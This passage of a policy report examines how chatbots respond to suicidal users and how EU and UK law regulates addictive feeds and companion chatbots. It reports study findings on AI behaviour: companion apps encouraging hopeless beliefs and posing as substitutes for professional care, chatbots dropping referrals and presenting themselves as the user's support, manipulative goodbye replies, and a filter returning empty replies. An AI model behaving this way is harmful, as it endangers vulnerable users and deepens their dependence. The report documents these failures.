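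In September 2026, by contrast, all 17 chatbots tested in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) recommended outside help. The study ran 2,550 scripted conversations, each beginning with an explicit disclosure of a passive wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intention to act. The chatbots recommended help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all first referrals named a specific resource.

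The script then refused the referral each time the chatbot recommended help, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of the same product, the newer one stopped sooner.

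Persistence alone is a poor measure of quality, as the replies after a refusal show:

| Chatbot | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about the user's safety | Replies asking what makes it hard to seek help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% |
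| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated its advice, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept checking on the user but stopped referring them to anyone else. Neither approach follows the suicide prevention training that many schools and workplaces give, which teaches people to find out why someone doesn't want help and address the obstacle. Only 2% of the replies that urged users to seek help asked about obstacles. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could make an isolated person more dependent on them.

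The test used the models without the instructions and extra safety systems that a consumer app may add, and its scripted user gave the same refusals whatever the chatbot wrote. Still, the wide variation shows why Oregon's duty to provide further help after a referral matters, since a law that requires only the first referral would not distinguish among these chatbots.

Other tests measure whether responses meet clinicians' standards. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. Most have about three user messages. Three language models judged the replies against a weighted checklist specific to each conversation, with nearly ten items on average. Muse Spark 1.2, the best of 25 models, satisfied 88.4% of the weighted items, and the median model satisfied 71.4%.

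The models were better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the items on harmless content, but 70.3% on practical resources and 46% on calming the situation. Scores were slightly lower for conversations with several user messages (68.5%) than for those with one (74.2%).

Models missed at least one recommended action involving resources in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The remaining 5.5% offered no route, which would be about 2% of all the conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis. Most failures involved incomplete or generic advice, such as giving a hotline number when the clinician also wanted the chatbot to help the user contact a relative.

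Long replies have more chances to satisfy a checklist, and adjusting for length moved Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. The total score was also only weakly linked to clinicians' overall view of a response. The scores are therefore better for finding specific weaknesses than for choosing the safest chatbot.

On one service, a safety filter separate from the model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about suicide planning. A test that rewards refusals would count each empty reply as a success.

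Vowels and colleagues tested 125 configurations of 33 models in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. The conversations also covered domestic violence and substance misuse. The best configurations scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk, and the lowest scored about 52. Nearly all did well on basic clinical judgement. They differed mainly in how well they explored the risk, for example by asking about its severity and what might protect the person. The average score for exploring risk was 79.9, and the lowest was 22.1. The high scores are consistent with DistressBench's results because its checklists require more specific actions.

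### Companion apps at different stages of a crisis

The state laws focus on companion chatbots, and the results for these are much worse. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public versions of Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at an earlier stage with passive suicidal thoughts and a later stage with an explicit plan. The study covered 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

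Companion apps provided crisis referrals far less often than general assistants did (5.4% compared with 82.9%). The researchers also counted harmful behaviours, such as encouraging hopeless beliefs or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five instances of these behaviours.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
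|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The Character.AI personas recognised the risk less often as the danger increased. They fully recognised it in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations about passive thoughts, but in only 16.7% to 28.3% of those about a plan. GPT-5.5 recognised it in nearly all conversations of both kinds and produced fewer harmful replies in those about a plan. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still produced many harmful replies.

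The three Character.AI personas used the same underlying model, and a friendly or clinical role did not make it safer, though a user might reasonably expect a character called "Therapist" to handle a crisis better than one called "Bully Cheerleader". Liao and colleagues did not test the same model without a character, so it is unclear from their figures how much of the problem came from role-play.

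A single language model, GPT-5.4, labelled all the replies. Six experts approved the definitions it used, but the study doesn't report a check of its labels against human ratings. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the safest products in the test. These problems could change the exact rates but are unlikely to explain a gap in referral rates as large as 5.4% to 82.9%. The conversations were set in Singapore, so they don't establish whether the apps comply with state law for users in California or New York.

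### Whether crisis lines help the people who contact them

The evidence on 988 is encouraging, though mostly indirect. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, studied 437 suicidal adults who called the line in 2020 and 2021, before it adopted the number 988. When interviewed about two weeks later, 88% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, and nearly 72% said it had helped a lot, according to *Most Callers Say 988 Suicide And Crisis Lifeline Saved Their Lives*.

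Callers' accounts deserve some weight, especially because more than half said they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their thoughts. But the study had no comparison group and could include only people who survived, could be reached and agreed to an interview. The callers were also adults who had decided to seek help, unlike a teenager who sees a phone number in an app and ignores it.

What happens during the call probably matters. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that two-thirds of callers worked with a counsellor on a plan for future suicidal thoughts. Those callers were more likely to say that the line had helped and had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. However, less distressed callers may have found it easier to make a plan, so the plans may not explain the difference.

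Population data support this. A study by Patel, Liu and Jena, published in JAMA and summarised by AJMC (2026), estimated how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if the 988 crisis line had not launched in July 2022. Actual deaths through 2024 were 11% below that estimate, or more than 4,300 fewer, according to Scientific American. GV Health News' *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds* reported that deaths were 18.2% below the estimate in the ten states where use of the line grew most and 10.6% below in the ten states with the lowest use.

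The difference between states supports the view that 988 saved lives. But deaths also fell well below the estimate in the states that used it least, so something else may explain much of the national decline. States that promoted 988 heavily may also have improved other mental health services. According to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026), the researchers could not say for certain that 988 was the sole cause.

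A referral also depends on someone being available to answer. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) found that the share of calls answered rose between July 2022 and September 2025, while the rates for texts and online chats varied, which matters for users who would rather type than speak. In a 2025 survey cited in KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, about three in four call centres reported staff shortages. False alerts that only display a number add little to the centres' workload, because few recipients will call, but an app that connected users automatically could send understaffed centres many mistaken contacts.

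### How many people follow a referral

Apparently no operator has published the share of users who contact a crisis line after a chatbot refers them. Evidence from other settings suggests the share is low. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people called after seeing crisis-line information during online searches about suicide. Many people also miss follow-up appointments after emergency care for a suicidal crisis. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes towards seeking help but, on average, have not changed their behaviour.

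A button that dials a crisis line makes calling easier, but some people think their problem isn't serious enough, don't want to talk to a stranger or fear that a counsellor will call the police. In a barrier-reduction intervention, people say what is stopping them and get a response to that concern. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a short automated version on Koko, an online peer-support service, in a randomised trial published in 2019. Among people who answered a follow-up survey a few hours later, those who received the intervention reported 23% more use of crisis services than those who did not. Fewer than half of the participants answered, so the result may not hold for everyone who received it.

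*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a later, automated smartphone version of this kind of intervention, with less encouraging results. Participants found it easy to use, rating its usability at 76.7 out of 100 on average, but few used any crisis resources. The study tested whether the tool was practical and was not designed to show that it increased calls. Together, the two studies suggest that asking about obstacles is worth trying but may have only a modest effect.

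Even a modest increase in the share of people who contact a crisis line after a referral could matter more than better detection. Suppose a detector finds 1,350 of 1,500 people at risk, and 5% of those it finds contact a crisis line after a referral, or about 68 people. Perfect detection would raise that to 75, while doubling the contact rate to 10% would raise it to 135. The 5% figure is only an illustration, but the advantage holds at any low contact rate because a detector that already finds 90% of people at risk has little room to improve. Companion apps that miss most crises would first need better detection and more frequent referrals.

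### Whether automatic hotline messages push people away

Some clinicians and researchers worry that an immediate hotline message can feel like a dismissal. A person who has just admitted something painful may take it as an attempt to end the conversation, and may hide similar thoughts next time. Krishnan and colleagues argue that excessive responses can take away a place where people felt safe to disclose, and so discourage them from seeking help later.

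Direct evidence that crisis messages make users stop confiding or avoid help is weak. No study seems to have shown real users different messages and measured either effect. Research on other services makes the concern plausible. Peart and colleagues cite interviews in which women who had experienced domestic abuse described withdrawing from further help after doctors responded dismissively. But a doctor's dismissal differs from an automatic message, especially if the chatbot continues the conversation.

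There is better evidence that automatic systems show referrals where they aren't needed. The rules that Lyu and colleagues tested added a line about professional help to nearly three-quarters of replies to borderline prompts. People who often see such a line when they don't need it may stop reading it, but the researchers did not measure this.

Some users may also lose a conversation that was helping them if a referral ends it. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The figure is self-reported and doesn't establish what would have happened without the app. It supports continuing the conversation after a referral, but companion apps handled explicit plans so badly in the tests that it is a poor reason to omit the referral.

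Researchers could test the objection by randomly assigning people who express suicidal thoughts to receive one of two replies. One would be a standard hotline message. The other would include the same number, but also acknowledge what the person wrote and ask what would make calling difficult. Researchers could compare how many people in each group contact a crisis line, how many keep talking about their distress, and how they feel a few days later. Both groups would receive a crisis referral, so the trial wouldn't withhold help from anyone and would probably comply with California's and New York's rules.

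## The EU Digital Services Act: a duty to reduce risks from design

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to work out how their design might harm people and to reduce the risk. It does not specifically require timers, break reminders or crisis referrals. But if a feed damages users' health because it never stops, the company may have to add a stopping point. The company chooses what kind, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can challenge its choice.

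### How the duty works

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. The Commission designates each one as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what users post and makes it available to the public, such as a social network or video app.

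Article 34 requires designated services to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and threats to elections. The category most relevant to endless feeds covers negative effects on minors and public health, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The company must look for harm from the design of the service as well as from what users post, and must consider how its recommender system contributes.

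The Act's articles don't mention addiction. Only its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, refer to interfaces that may stimulate addictive behaviour. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term "addictive design" first appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text in two proposals from autumn 2026. Under the existing Act, the Commission has to treat addictive design as a risk to minors or to well-being.

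Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. Its examples include changing the design of the service and adapting the recommender system. The duty can therefore cover the weights in a ranking formula.

Suppose a video app's records show that many 14-year-olds are still watching at 1 a.m. on school nights. The company should identify this as a risk and analyse how autoplay, notifications and ranking contribute to it. It could switch off autoplay late in the evening, give watch time less weight in ranking or close the feed overnight. It could also show a reminder, but if nearly everyone dismissed it, the Commission could argue that the measure wasn't effective.

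Article 38 requires designated services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The service might show posts in order of publication, or videos that are popular across the country. In this version, watching bleak videos would not lead the service to recommend more of them to a distressed teenager. But the service doesn't have to make this version the default, and a list of popular videos can also be endless.

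Every year, the company must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. It must later publish the audit report and its risk assessment, though it can remove confidential information. The Commission can demand internal documents and data, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also impose daily penalties if the company doesn't comply with a decision.

Before fining a company for breaching these duties, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it see the evidence and reply. The company can also offer commitments, which become binding if the Commission accepts them. The case can then end without a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

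### The guidelines on protecting minors

Article 28 covers many more services. Any online platform accessible to minors, except a micro or small enterprise, must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission supervises the very large services, and national regulators supervise the rest (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

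In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what this means in practice. They come much closer than the Act does to prescribing stopping points.

| Feature | What the guidelines recommend for minors |
|---|---|
| Autoplay | Off by default |
| Infinite scroll | Not exposing minors to it where it serves mainly to increase engagement and may lead to excessive use |
| Push notifications | Off by default, and always off during normal sleeping hours |
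| Time-management tools | Easy to use, and effective enough to deter minors from spending more time |
| Chatbots built into a platform | Not switched on automatically or promoted to minors, with a clear warning that talking to one differs from talking to a person |

The guidelines generally let minors switch a feature back on, though the platform shouldn't encourage them to. Under California's Adam's Law, by contrast, only a parent can change a child's default settings. The recommendation on time-management tools is stricter than most American notice laws because it concerns whether the tools work. A reminder that appears on time but has no effect would satisfy SB 243 but not the guidelines.

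The guidelines aren't binding. A European Parliament summary (2026) describes them as measures that platforms "can take to comply" with Article 28, and notes that the Commission planned to evaluate them in 2026. The Commission uses the guidelines as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has met its duty. A platform may protect minors in other ways, but it has to show that they work. Following every recommendation doesn't guarantee compliance.

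### TikTok Lite: a case that ended in 105 days

In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. TikTok restricted the rewards to adults, but the Commission doubted that its age checks would keep children out.

The Commission opened a case on 22 April. It suspected that TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing the risks, including addiction, and it threatened to order a suspension. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It then committed to withdraw the scheme permanently from the EU and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal, and the Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August.

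No EU law specifically prohibited paying people to watch videos, but the general duty covered the scheme. That breadth is the main advantage of this kind of law over a list of banned features. The case was also unusually easy because the scheme was new, operated in only two EU countries and could end without affecting the main app. The Commission could also ask for a risk assessment that should have existed before the launch, so it didn't need to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone. Because the case ended with commitments, it produced no ruling on when a design is addictive.

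### The case against TikTok's main app

The Commission had opened a wider investigation into TikTok in February 2024, two months before the TikTok Lite case. The wider investigation covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system (Scottish Legal News, *EU investigation concludes TikTok is too addictive*).

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that these features breached the Act. It argued that constantly "rewarding" users with new content could put them into an "autopilot mode" that weakens self-control and may lead to compulsive use. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how the features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, including that of minors and vulnerable adults. Investigators pointed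 to two indicators in particular: how much minors used the app at night and how often users reopened it (PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*).

These indicators suit the purpose better than total time does. An hour of videos on a Saturday afternoon and an hour at 2 a.m. on a school night look the same in a daily average, but the child loses sleep in the second case. Someone who opens the app 60 times a day for a minute each time may also have less control over the habit than someone who watches for an hour and stops.

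The Commission found that TikTok's existing screen-time tools and parental controls did not seem to reduce the risks effectively because users could easily dismiss or overlook them, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. It also said that parental controls require time and skill from parents. The evidence on prompts, including the tiny effect in TikTok's own test, supports the first criticism.

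The Commission said TikTok needed to change the "basic design" of the service, and gave three examples: disabling features such as infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender system. "Over time" could mean phasing out infinite scroll for everyone, or switching it off once a user has been scrolling for a while. The Commission didn't specify how long an effective break should last or whether users could skip it.

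TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The article also cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. With that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

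Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) called the findings "overdue but welcome" and urged the Commission to show that it could enforce the law.

### The "rabbit hole" findings and the Meta case

The Commission issued further preliminary findings on TikTok's protection of minors in July 2026 and on its recommender system on 6 November. The November findings concern what the feed shows as well as how long people watch it. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more videos of that kind the feed recommends. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this can harm users' mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

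This resembles the coroner's finding about "binge periods" in Molly Russell's case. A break reminder would briefly interrupt such a sequence, but the user would return to the same kind of video. Changing the recommender system could prevent the sequence from forming.

Officials told journalists that the Commission had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system, and one said the case was "addressing a business model". Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, also reported that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission complained that TikTok hadn't analysed them properly or set up suitable safeguards. A company therefore can't satisfy Article 34 just by naming a risk. But the duty can also discourage candour, since a company that records a danger in detail gives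 the regulator evidence that it knew about the danger.

Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the reasoning has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. In a parallel case against Meta, the Commission issued preliminary findings on 10 July 2026 that Facebook and Instagram had addictive designs, including autoplay and infinite scroll. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, put the possible fine at up to $12 billion. Preliminary findings can't require a company to change anything, although they give it a strong reason to negotiate. Some headlines nonetheless described the findings against Meta as an order or demand to remove these features, including Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

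### Reach against speed

The dates of the cases show how much slower the Act works when it threatens a company's main product.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | None | Permanent withdrawal, binding from 5 August 2024 |
| TikTok: addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | No final decision announced |
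| TikTok: protection of minors | 19 February 2024 | July 2026 | No final decision announced |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | No final decision announced |
| Meta: addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 | No final decision announced |

The Commission took almost two years to reach preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive features, and more than two and a half years on its rabbit holes. A child who was 14 when the investigation began was 16 or 17 by November 2026. The Act sets no deadline for a final decision. In its case against the social network X over transparency and deceptive design, the Commission imposed a €120 million fine in December 2025, about 17 months after its preliminary findings. At the same pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive features would come in July 2027, and TikTok could then appeal to the EU's courts.

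The delay comes partly from the wording of the duty, since the Commission has to show that a company's measures aren't "reasonable, proportionate and effective". This vague wording is also a problem for a company that wants to comply, because its designers can't tell from the February findings whether a two-minute pause after an hour would be enough.

Officials seem to accept some of this criticism. In September 2026 a senior Commission official said that a list of dos and don'ts on matters such as addictive design could speed up enforcement of the Act (Brandstätter (2026), *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don'ts list, EU official says*). Members of the European Parliament had already pressed the Commission to enforce the Act rapidly against endless scroll and autoplay (Lewis Silkin (2025)). Dittmer (2026), a researcher at Amnesty International, goes further in *Can EU Action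 Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* and argues that meaningful reform needs binding rules. Amnesty had published two studies of how TikTok's feed leads children towards depressive and suicidal content.

The EU's process is slower than California's, but it could achieve more if the Commission's cases succeed. California's break reminder became compulsory less than three months after the governor signed SB 243, but such reminders barely change how long people stay. The Commission's cases could lead to changes in ranking, autoplay and night-time use for adults as well as children. So far, though, the only design change that the addictive-design cases have clearly secured is the end of a rewards scheme that was never available to most Europeans.

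### Which chatbots the Act covers

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Stanciuc (2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), it was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules. No other chatbot appears to have been designated since. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include reducing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

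The designation is based on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, a function with 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people use ChatGPT mainly for conversation, often without search. It is unclear whether the Act covers those conversations. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function among them.

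A teenager who asks ChatGPT for the opening hours of a swimming pool is clearly using the search engine. If the same teenager then spends three hours writing about feeling lonely, the model may never search the web. On a narrow reading of the Act, OpenAI wouldn't have to assess the risks of that conversation. The broader reading, which would cover it, is more convincing because both exchanges take place in the same window with the same model, and the user may not know when a search occurs. But OpenAI could contest that reading, and the Commission hasn't yet had to decide.

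Even on the broader reading, the guidelines on minors don't apply to ChatGPT as a search engine, because Article 28 covers online platforms and a search engine isn't one. Specialist companion apps probably have too few European users for designation. They may not be online platforms either, since a private conversation with a chatbot isn't available to the public. An app on which users publish their own characters might qualify in part.

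The Act covers a chatbot inside a designated platform such as Instagram or Snapchat, because the chatbot is a feature of that service. It does not cover most stand-alone chatbots, whereas several American state bills exempted embedded ones.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots of any size, but its relevant rules are narrow. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability, to materially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition has applied since February 2025, and violations can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

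A companion chatbot that answers "goodbye" by hinting at a secret is being manipulative, but the short delay that De Freitas and colleagues measured is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have to show that many such replies had seriously harmed someone over weeks or months, or were likely to. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not write the Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

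Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with AI by their first interaction, unless this is obvious. The exception resembles California's rule for adults. The Act doesn't require providers to repeat the notice during a long conversation. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act requires a crisis protocol. A designated service might need one to reduce a risk to users' well-being, but a small companion app has no comparable duty under either law.

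### The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that would replace some of this discretion with specific rules. The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, would make parts of the 2025 guidelines binding. Galissaire explains that Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay and endless feeds "without meaningful breaks", and notifications designed to pull minors back. Children aged 13 and 14 could use these platforms only through a limited account with parental supervision and screen-time restrictions.

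The proposal would require a stopping point for the first time in EU law, although regulators would still have to decide which breaks are meaningful. Because the proposal uses the word "likely", they would not have to prove what a company intended.

Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a minor wrote in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, monitor them afterwards. Inside social networks and games, chatbots couldn't switch on automatically or appear prominently.

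The rule on memory closely resembles the one in Adam's Law, but the rule on dependency is harder to apply than California's list of fourteen kinds of conduct. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message is obviously harmful, so a provider would have to predict the effect of months of such messages before release. The same design may be safe for a 17-year-old but create dependency in a 10-year-old. Roeingh adds that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how developers train their models, even though training can make a chatbot agreeable and human-like enough to feel like a friend.

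The KIDS Act would apply its protections unless the provider had established that a user was over 18, so companies would no longer have an incentive to avoid learning users' ages. Authorities would supervise chatbots under the AI Act and social media under the Digital Services Act. A chatbot built into a social network might then involve both sets of regulators, and Galissaire warns that coordination between them will become more important.

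On 11 November, the Commission published the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would protect adults as well as children. It would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the size or business model of the company, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban could therefore cover the small companion apps that the Digital Services Act misses, though it is unclear whether a chatbot's own replies count as part of the interface. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU.

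The proposal would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). This is weaker than the default settings in the 2025 guidelines because users have to find the switch and want to use it. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital-rights group EDRi, likewise argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. For adults, though, a switch has some merit, since many people enjoy autoplay and a ban would take it from them. Asking users to choose when they first open the app would respect that preference without relying on a hidden menu.

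In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome significant advances in the proposal but find that parts of it need clarification or substantive improvement. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time.

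Neither proposal is law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still change both. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Digital Services Act entered into force 23 months after it was proposed. If the Digital Fairness Act takes as long, the off switch would become compulsory in late 2029.

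## The UK Online Safety Act: children's codes for feeds and chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates children's feeds mainly by restricting what appears in them. Since 25 July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from several kinds of harmful content. Neither the Act nor the codes under it limit how long a child may watch. The Act also did not cover many chatbots. In 2026 Parliament gave ministers new powers in both areas. By early December the government had proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, promised overnight curfews for older teenagers and opened a consultation on chatbots.

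### Duties in the Act, measures in the codes

Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) places duties of care on search services and on user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post. It requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to issue codes of practice for those duties. Unlike the strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, the duties apply to services of any size, although a small company may need to do less to meet them.

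The Act divides content that is legal but harmful to children into three groups.

| Group | What it includes | The service's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography; content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it |
| Priority content | Bullying, hateful abuse, graphic violence, dangerous stunts and similar material | Protect children in the age groups at risk |
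| Non-designated content | Anything else that poses a material risk of significant harm to many children; Ofcom has identified depression content and content that shames body types | Protect children in the age groups at risk |

Ofcom published its Protection of Children Codes in April 2025, one for user-to-user services and one for search. Companies don't have to follow the codes, but the law treats a company that does as having met the relevant duty. A company that uses another method must keep a record of what it did and be able to show Ofcom that the method meets the duty. The European Commission's guidelines on minors don't guarantee that a company following them will be treated as compliant.

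The guarantee lets a company's engineers know what they have to build, which the Commission's findings against TikTok did not. But it can also lead companies to do no more than the codes recommend. If a company's risk assessment reveals a danger for which the code recommends no measures, the company can follow the code, leave the danger in place and still comply.

### How the codes change a child's feed

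A video app with a personalised feed and many teenage users must first complete a children's risk assessment, which existing services had to do by 24 July 2025. For each kind of harmful content, the company must estimate how likely children in different age groups are to encounter it and how badly it could affect them, taking its algorithms into account. If it rates the risk as medium or high, the code's measures on recommender systems apply.

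The company then has to know which users are children. The codes call for "highly effective" age assurance, which Ofcom defines as technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Acceptable methods include facial age estimation, matching a face to photo identification, and checks through a bank, credit card or mobile network. Entering a birth date doesn't count, so the standard is much stricter than California's device signal, which relies on an age that someone enters during setup. A company that doesn't want to check ages can give every user the protected feed instead.

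For children, the app must keep content that is likely to be primary priority content out of the feed altogether. It must make other harmful content less prominent. Ofcom doesn't prescribe a formula, but a company could do both by multiplying each post's ranking score by a safety factor:

adjusted score = *d* × score

Here *d* is 0 for a video that probably promotes self-harm, 1 for a harmless one, and between 0 and 1 for bullying or depression content. A bullying video with a score of 0.8 and a *d* of 0.25 would fall to 0.2, behind every harmless video that scored above 0.2.

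Exclusion is a much stronger measure than demotion. A demoted video can still be recommended, and a child who scrolls for three hours may get further down the ranking than one who stops after ten minutes. Demotion could therefore protect the heaviest users least. It also suits depression content poorly, because the harm may come from watching fifty sad videos in a row rather than from any single one. A system that adjusts scores one post at a time doesn't necessarily prevent "binge periods" like those the coroner described in Molly Russell's case.

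Finally, large services (those with more than seven million monthly UK users) should let children give negative feedback on recommended content, and their recommender systems should take account of it. This helps children who know they dislike what they see, but a depressed teenager who finds bleak videos comforting is unlikely to give negative feedback, so this measure can only supplement the filters.

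### Why a child can still scroll all night

These measures protect children from particular kinds of content. A 14-year-old could lose four hours of sleep watching football clips from 11 p.m. until 3 a.m. on a school night without the feed showing anything that the code asks the company to exclude or demote. But if the feed recommends a video promoting an eating disorder to a child who opens the app for only two minutes, the company may have failed in its duty.

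The Act requires a company's risk assessment to consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as automatic playing of content. A company might conclude that autoplay makes a child more likely to reach harmful videos late at night. But the codes contain no measure that switches autoplay off, sets a limit or requires a break, so this conclusion need not lead the company to add a stopping point.

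That approach fits the coroner's findings about Molly Russell, which concerned the content she saw more than the time she spent online. But it means the British codes do not address what the European Commission calls addictive design.

### Crisis information in search results

The nearest British equivalent of an American crisis referral is in the codes for search. They recommend that large general search services respond to queries about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with crisis-prevention information, whether the queries are general or seek practical instructions. The results page should prominently show a helpline and a link to support from a reputable organisation.

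Google had shown helplines for some of these searches for years, so the measure partly turns an existing practice into one that Ofcom can enforce. It is also easier to apply than a chatbot's crisis protocol, because a search engine can match known terms instead of interpreting a long conversation. But the measure has no equivalent to Oregon's duty to provide further help, so a search engine need not do more if the user ignores the helpline and searches again. Only a minority of people seem to call a helpline after seeing one.

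A related measure in the code for user-to-user services has them direct children to support at certain moments, such as when a child reports or searches for content about suicide. Neither code requires services to watch for signs of a crisis in what users write privately.

### What has changed since July 2025

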